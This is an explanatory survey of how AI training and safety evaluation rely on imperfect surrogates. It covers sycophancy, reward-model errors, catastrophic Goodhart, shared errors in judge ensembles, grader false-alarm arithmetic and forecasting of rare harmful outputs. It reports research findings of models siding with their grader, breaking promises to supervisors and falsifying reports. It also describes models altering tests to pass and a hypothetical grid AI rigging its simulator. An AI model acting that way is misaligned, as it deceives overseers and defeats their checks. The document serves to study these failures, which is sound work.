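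OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early account of why an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and the use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

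OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update.

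The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would also do well in the trial. A useful check has to measure something that the training signal leaves out. The testers' impressions did this, at least in part, although they were vague and hard to weigh against numbers. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would be willing to block a release based on such impressions, even when user trials look good.

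### Models that side with their grader

In these cases, optimisation finds the surrogate's errors even though the policy has no representation of the surrogate. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might one day manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do, and warned that their formulas could then stop holding.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for an early form of this. They asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended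 behaviour.

The method tests whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users' by changing its beliefs about them. Researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the difference in their quotation marks shows whose preference the model follows. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI system acting on it, so the model cannot copy the behaviour from them.

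Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict did not involve the grader. The later versions therefore seem more inclined to side with the grader in particular, rather than more willing to follow whatever the documents described.

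They then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

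In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version was more honest than the earlier version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Results were similar in a test where the model had to choose whether to falsify a report.

The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they passed by altering the tests. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one of them, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

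The trend over training comes from only one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on some tests. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They suspect that this training was only partly effective.

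If the finding is right, testing the real system is a weaker safeguard here than in the other engineering and AI cases. A steel beam behaves the same in a laboratory as in a bridge under the same load, so a physical test can correct the surrogate. On the same task, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it held one belief about its grader and 13% when it held another. A developer who tested it only while it believed that honesty was rewarded would have measured its behaviour correctly but would not have known how it would act once that belief changed.

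## Reward models: large errors in rarely sampled answers

A reward model may be badly wrong about answers that the policy's starting model almost never gives. Developers usually trust a reward model because it predicts people's choices well on test comparisons and because a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, but neither rules out these errors.

### Low test error and high regret

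Regret measures how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study reward models that have a low average error on their training distribution but lead to a policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch. With J as a policy's average true reward, they define:

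regret = (J_best − J)/(J_best − J_worst)

The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

They prove that if every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the training data, a small enough average error keeps the regret below any chosen level L. In the argument for a single prompt, let the true rewards run from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability of the rarest answer in the data.

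1. Suppose the policy chooses the answer with the highest learned reward, and that its true reward is at least L below the best answer's.
2. The reward model must then overrate the chosen answer, underrate the best one, or both, by at least L in total.
3. Both answers have a probability of at least q, so these errors alone add at least qL to the average error.
4. An average error below qL therefore guarantees a regret below L.

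In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the bound for tasks with many steps. It has the same form, with an extra factor of 1/√2 and a task-dependent factor. It is within a factor of √2 of the best possible bound.

The guarantee is of little practical use because q is so small. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers, so the rarest has a probability close to zero, and the average error would have to be even smaller. For example, suppose a prompt asks how to build a bomb, and a chatbot can answer in three ways:

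| Answer | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in plain English | 9.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions in a rare style | 0.01% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model's average error is 0.0001 × 1.1, or 0.00011. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the instructions in the rare style, so its regret is 1. A test set of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing none in that style, in which case the measured error is zero. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. In Fluri's version of this example, the rare style replaces every space with a cat emoji.

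Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low average error does not rule out high regret. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model with an average error below ε, and the answers of some high-regret policy make up less than ε of the data. A reward model that gives those answers the top score and scores everything else correctly would be accepted, yet it would rank that policy first. Collecting different data may not help. If there are 100 separate styles of harmful answer, at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less, so with an ε of 1%, every possible data distribution allows high regret.

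With a KL penalty, the reward model must overrate a rare answer by more before the trained policy favors it, but the average error can still be tiny. Under a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/λ), where π₀ is its probability under the starting model and r is its learned reward. Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that the shares in the table are also the starting model's probabilities. The rare style then needs a learned reward of 1.91 to make up half of the trained policy's answers, and 2.37 to make up 99%. At 2.37, the average error is only 0.00024. For an answer with share q, the extra overrating needed is roughly λ log(1/q), which grows slowly as the answer becomes rarer, while the answer's weight in the average error falls in proportion to q.

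Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models trained on human comparisons. The guarantee fails if every prompt has a bad answer to which the starting model gives a low enough probability. With a penalty, their positive result guarantees only that the trained policy has less regret than the starting model.

These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution count as unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. A network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in English may well also penalise versions with emojis. Lukas Fluri expects reward learning to do better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real errors arise this way. He suggests the mismatch as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give answers its developers trained it to refuse.

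### Heavy-tailed errors

In the bomb example, the rare answer's score was only slightly above the refusal's. If a reward model sometimes gives enormous scores, a policy can raise its average score while barely moving from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this case. They write the proxy reward U as the true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

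A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose that large errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed over the starting model's answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average proxy reward above any chosen target and a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. They construct it as follows:

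1. Choose a high score t and the desired gain c.
2. Raise the frequency of answers that score above t to c/t, and leave the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged.
3. The high-scoring answers add about c or more to the average proxy reward, because c/t × t = c.
4. The KL divergence is about α log(α/q), where α = c/t is the new frequency of these answers and q is the old one. As t grows, α falls in proportion to 1/t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero.

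If the true value is light-tailed, its average barely changes when the KL divergence is close to zero. The average proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the average true value stays almost the same. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For example, suppose the starting model gives an answer with a score of 10,000 once in 100 million samples. A policy that gives it once in 1,000 samples raises the average score by 10. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.001 × log(100,000), or 0.01 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers. If the scores had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require at least 10²/2 = 50 nats.

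Under a power law in which a score of t has a probability of 1/t², even higher scores give the same gain for less:

| Score | Frequency under the starting model | Frequency under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million billion | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.000002 |

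The new policy can have a safety problem even if the average true value of its answers is unchanged. If the answers that score 10,000 are harmful, the new policy gives them 100,000 times as often as the starting model did.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives guarantees for KL-regularised training with an imperfect reward, but it also assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

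### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores were approximately normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

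Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also used an optimiser to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a tiny divergence gave a large gain.

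The evidence therefore suggests that the errors are light-tailed, though the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of the true value, more optimisation should keep improving the answers, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value.

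In an example adapted from theirs, true value has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about answers with a true value above 1 or below -1, but its error on the rest has a standard deviation of 2. An answer with a proxy reward of 10, or even 100, then almost certainly has a large error and a true value of at most 1. If every answer had an independent error of that size, the expected true value would be 2 at a proxy reward of 10, and 20 at 100.

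Dependence between the error and the true value does not always cause this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the true value. If both are normally distributed and the true value varies more than the error, optimisation keeps raising the true value even when the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, the largest errors tend to occur on the worst answers, and optimisation drives the true value down to its minimum. A developer therefore needs to know which answers have the large errors as well as the tail of the error.

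### Capability and the amount of human feedback

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences a reward function must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two levels. The first is the performance of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want, such as a robot that falls over and lies still. The second is the performance of a capable agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want, which they expect to be far worse.

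Their main theorem assumes that:

- the designer fixes the reward function in advance, and it depends only on outcomes
- the agent knows how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises this function
- the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution
- those rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about

To avoid catastrophe, the reward function must then contain at least this many bits of information about people's preferences:

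(1/p) × D(v, w)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips with success probabilities v and w, where v is the safety threshold and w is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated function, plus half its standard deviation. If v is 0.5 and w is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits. A human choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so supplying that many would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

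The factor 1/p arises because identifying one safe outcome does not help if the agent cannot bring it about. In effect, the designer needs a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one the agent can achieve.

The agent's capability makes it dangerous here. In one example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI system maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable system could not do this. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even a reward function with very little information can improve on the uninformed policy if the designer limits optimisation by the right amount. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem does not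 show how to find that amount.

A critic would probably reject the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under it, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next, whereas people train networks because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with independence only between groups. They argue that 1/p could stay in the millions or billions, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. The critic could reply that some safe groups are broad and easy to reach. If the agent could almost always reach a group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt", p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 4 bits. How much a designer must specify therefore depends on how well reward models generalise, which the theorem does not settle.

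In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers also criticise measures such as regret. A regret of 1 corresponds to what a capable, malicious agent would do, and high regret alone does not show whether people would have been better off without the agent. They propose comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

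### Bounded rewards, other penalties and pessimism

Developers can limit the effect of enormous scores by capping the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) converts each score into the predicted probability that a person would prefer the answer to a reference answer, so the reward cannot exceed 1. If the model gives the 10,000-point answer once in 1,000 times, that answer then adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, instead of 10.

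This conversion doesn't help the chatbot in the bomb example if it trains without a penalty, because the order of the answers stays the same and the rare style still ranks first. Combining a bounded reward with a KL penalty gives more protection, because the penalty limits how much more common any answer can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a λ of 0.1, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most e^10, or about 22,000. An answer that the starting model gives once in 100 million times would make up at most about 0.02% of the trained policy's answers.

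Limiting the reward can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If its developers limit the reward, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

Another option is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. At order 2, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average squared ratio of new to old probability, taken over the starting model's answers. For the policy that gives the 10,000-point answer once in 1,000 times, it is log 101, or 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 for KL divergence.

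They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. The proof covers tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not power laws. In their experiments, they made the training reward heavy-tailed artificially because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while with a Rényi penalty it rose and levelled off. They saw a similar difference when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, which produced heavier tails without any artificial change. The gold reward came from another reward model, so the results do not rule out errors that both models share.

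Pessimism lowers the score of an answer when the reward model is uncertain about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules are versions of one formula:

pessimistic score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average runs over the plausible values of the reward r, which could be the scores from several reward models. The result approaches the ordinary mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. A two-term expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose four reward models score an answer at 3, 3, 3 and −1. The mean is 2, the minimum is −1, and the full formula with β = 1 gives 0.33. If all four score it at 3, the result is 3 for any β.

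*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that further training can make a single reward model pessimistic. Policies optimised against this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas policies could exploit the original model when there was no penalty. The result is encouraging, but a pessimistic model helps only if it is pessimistic about the answers the policy finds.

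### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they make different mistakes, averaging their scores reduces the error, and developers can treat disagreement as a sign that some of them are wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) studied this approach. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts that ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, and more so when the members already differed before their reward training. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies could still exploit errors common to every member.

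Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same training data, which can pass a preference for long answers, for example, to every member. When a style is missing from the data, a member's score for it depends largely on the weights the member started with, so members with the same starting weights are likely to make similar mistakes. Members have even more in common in ensembles that use less compute. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some of these ensembles use a single network with several output layers, while others give each member its own small set of added weights. Researchers who compared the two designs found that separate added weights protected better against reward hacking.

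Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why disagreement does not reveal shared errors. In a simple case, the score from judge j is:

score_j = quality + c + u_j

Here c is the error that all the judges share on an answer, and u_j is the judge's own error. All these errors are independent and average zero over answers. With J judges:

- the variance of the error in the average score is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
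- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the judges' scores, is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that comes from u. The shared error c does not appear in the formula for disagreement, so the judges can agree closely and all be wrong. No other calculation on the scores can reveal c either, because lowering an answer's true quality by 1 and raising c by 1 would leave every judge's score unchanged. Kriging's standard deviation has a similar limitation, because it also comes from the surrogate itself.

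Afrin and Shihab tested judges from several model families and found that four judges reduced the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the error only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

They also tested how well five judges could pick the best of 32 answers to school maths problems with known answers. On 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the minimum or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, was reliably better than averaging. The ensemble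 also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than single judges did. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the comparison may not hold for stronger models.

Using judges from different model families is not enough to prevent overoptimisation during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on maths problems with rewards from four language-model judges by different developers, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' average score kept rising.

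Detecting a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as known answers or human ratings. Another learned judge is a poor substitute, because random noise in its scores can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the others. Two outside sources with unrelated errors can solve this problem, and Afrin and Shihab use them to derive an upper limit on how much an ensemble overstates quality. The limit was too loose to be useful with the 80 pairs of answers in their maths test, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

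Checking the trained policy's answers can take far fewer human ratings than checking the starting model's, because optimisation makes the rare answers much more common. In the bomb example, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 of the starting model's answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare style, but the policy trained without a KL penalty uses it every time. For the 10,000-point answer, the same chance would require reading about 300 million of the starting model's answers or about 3,000 of the trained policy's. These numbers assume that the reviewer tries the prompt that produces the harmful answer.

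## Language models as graders of harmful answers

To measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers before releasing it, a developer sends it thousands of prompts and has a second language model, called a grader or judge, mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The share marked harmful becomes a safety figure. The grader is a surrogate for a careful human reader. Unlike a reward model's scores, its verdicts are only counted, not used for training, so its mistakes can distort the figure even if no model has learned to exploit them.

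*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts on hazardous subjects, and several graders jointly judge the answers. A chatbot can earn the top grade only if they flag no more than 12 answers (0.1%). MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few harmful answers as possible, which made false alarms common. It considers grader error the largest source of uncertainty in the results. The lower grades compare a chatbot with reference models that the same graders have judged, so much of the bias cancels out, but the top grade involves no such comparison.

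### The arithmetic of a rare harm

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and that a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless answers, or 999. In total, it flags 1.08% of the answers, about 11 times the true rate of harmful answers, and only 7% of the answers it flags are harmful.

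*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, gives the general formula. If π is the true rate of harm, the share of flags that are right is:

π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies it to the same grader at different rates of harm:

| True rate of harm | Flagged share | Flagged share divided by true rate | Flags that are right |
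|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.5% | 0.81 | 99% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.89 | 90% |
| 1% | 1.79% | 1.8 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 11 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 | 0.8% |

Developers often check graders on test sets where harmful answers are common. On a set that is half harmful, this grader agrees with people on 89.5% of answers, and nearly all its flags are right. But it is almost useless for measuring a rare harm. If a developer cut the chatbot's rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.01%, the share of answers flagged would barely change. Overall agreement does not reveal this problem. At a true rate of 0.1%, the grader agrees with people on 99% of answers, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 99.9%.

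Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the flagged share overestimates the true rate when the true rate is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), and underestimates it when the true rate is above that threshold. For this grader, the threshold is 4.8%.

### Correcting the flagged share

If an analyst knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

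true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079/0.79, or 0.1%. The analyst can measure sensitivity and specificity on a balanced set, because the formula allows for a different rate of harm in use. But the formula relies on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity in use as on the labelled set.

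The formula subtracts the expected false alarms from the flagged share. False alarms make up almost all of that share here, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect. If the analyst assumes 99.1% instead of 99%, the result is 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. With 98.9%, the result is negative. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% gives 0.11%.

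Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human-labelled harmless answers, because the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.99 × 0.01/n). If people instead labelled 38,000 randomly chosen answers and ignored the grader, they would measure the rate of harm itself to within about 0.03 percentage points, so the correction is a poor use of labels here. It works better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide, but that width is 100 times the rate of harm considered here.

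Real calibration sets are much smaller than 38,000 answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports 859 labelled answers from 15 original prompts. Nine people labelled 40 of the answers, and one reviewer labelled the rest. MLCommons used the set to compare and select graders. Even if all 859 answers were harmless and independent, they would measure a specificity of 99% only to within about 0.7 percentage points.

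Having people read only the flagged answers takes less work. In the example, about 1,350 flagged answers would contain 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the share of correct flags with a 95% margin of error of about a fifth of its value. Multiplying that share by the share of all answers that are flagged gives 0.08%, the rate of harm that the grader catches. This calculation does not need the specificity, but it leaves out the harmful answers that the grader misses. Those make up about 1 in 5,000 of the unflagged answers, so finding 100 of them would require reading about half a million.

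The correction formula cannot recover a true rate when a grader flags nothing. This happened with one set of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the formula to pairs of peer-review comments, sets negative results to zero, and a zero produced this way means only that false alarms could explain every flag.

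### How graders compare with human readers

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of language models that accept audio, checked its grader against human labels on 500 answers. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they considered safe. It agreed with the human labels on 91% of all the answers and on 81% of those it flagged. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then added harmless related content, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative.

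More than a third of the answers in the sample were unsafe. If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity where only 1 answer in 1,000 was harmful, it would flag nearly 14% of answers, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those flags would be correct. A cautious chatbot may often explain its refusals, so it could score poorly on safety for answers that people would approve of.

The ground truth is sometimes unclear. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five graders matched the majority vote of three people on whether an answer was harmful in 89.6% of 500 cases. About three-fifths of the disagreements concerned borderline severity, a quarter depended on cultural context, and only 13% were clear mistakes by the graders. When careful readers disagree about more than 1 answer in 1,000, a harm rate of 0.1% depends partly on whose labels the developer uses.

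*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Researchers used several kinds of attack to make four open models give harmful answers, then had people label 6,642 answers that one grader, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other graders on a balanced subset, and on average these did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Their accuracy also varied with the attack and with the model that wrote the answers. On answers to plain harmful requests, one grader's accuracy ranged from 45% for a Llama model to 58% for a Gemma model.

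These figures measure graders' accuracy only on the preselected answers. The preselection removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left answers that had already misled one grader or were actually harmful. The results are still relevant to using a second grader to check the first one's flags, because when all the other graders had misjudged an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too. The graders shared errors, as the members of the reward-model ensembles do.

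Variation between models is also a problem for the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the grader behaves the same way on all of them, and that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. A grader with 54% accuracy on a balanced set has a sum of 1.08, so the formula divides by 0.08, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by 12.5.

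Repeated sampling increases false alarms. Many tests draw several answers to each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the grader flags any of them. A grader with a specificity of 99% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on heavy sampling and had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

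Other graders mostly err by missing harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four models built for content moderation. They raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

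### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Even a perfect grader can judge only the answers in the test, and a chatbot may receive millions of times as many prompts in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of these from a small sample. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on another attempt. They estimate this probability, p, for each test prompt, and extrapolate the highest values using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima:

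1. Draw m prompts at random from the kind expected in use, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/(m + 1) of all prompts should score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b.
5. For n prompts in use, set the share to 1/n. The line then gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a forecast of the highest p among them.

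If the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this made-up example it halves:

| One prompt in | −log p | p for that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would get a harmful answer about once in seven attempts.

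Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on Claude models, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. A related forecast, of the chance of at least one harmful answer, went up to 500,000 prompts, but nobody has checked the method on billions.

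The method assumes that the tail stays straight and that the test prompts include the kinds that will turn out riskiest. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how either assumption can fail. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, or if a dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test. In one of their experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They also measured the probability that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

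To fix this, they train the model until its tail follows the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided graders by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. This takes little compute and is exact, but it leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

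A language model grader's false alarms could ruin the forecast. In the table, the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a p of 1 in 3,000. A grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless answers, so even for that prompt, false alarms would outnumber harmful answers by roughly 30 to 1. The ten highest values would then come from the prompts whose harmless answers the grader most often flags, and the line would extrapolate the grader's errors.

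In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a grader to flag harmful answers. They estimated the probability of a flagged answer with importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered, less safe version of the model. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from several unaltered models. For one Llama model, the share of requests with at least one flagged answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer to 74% with 10,000.

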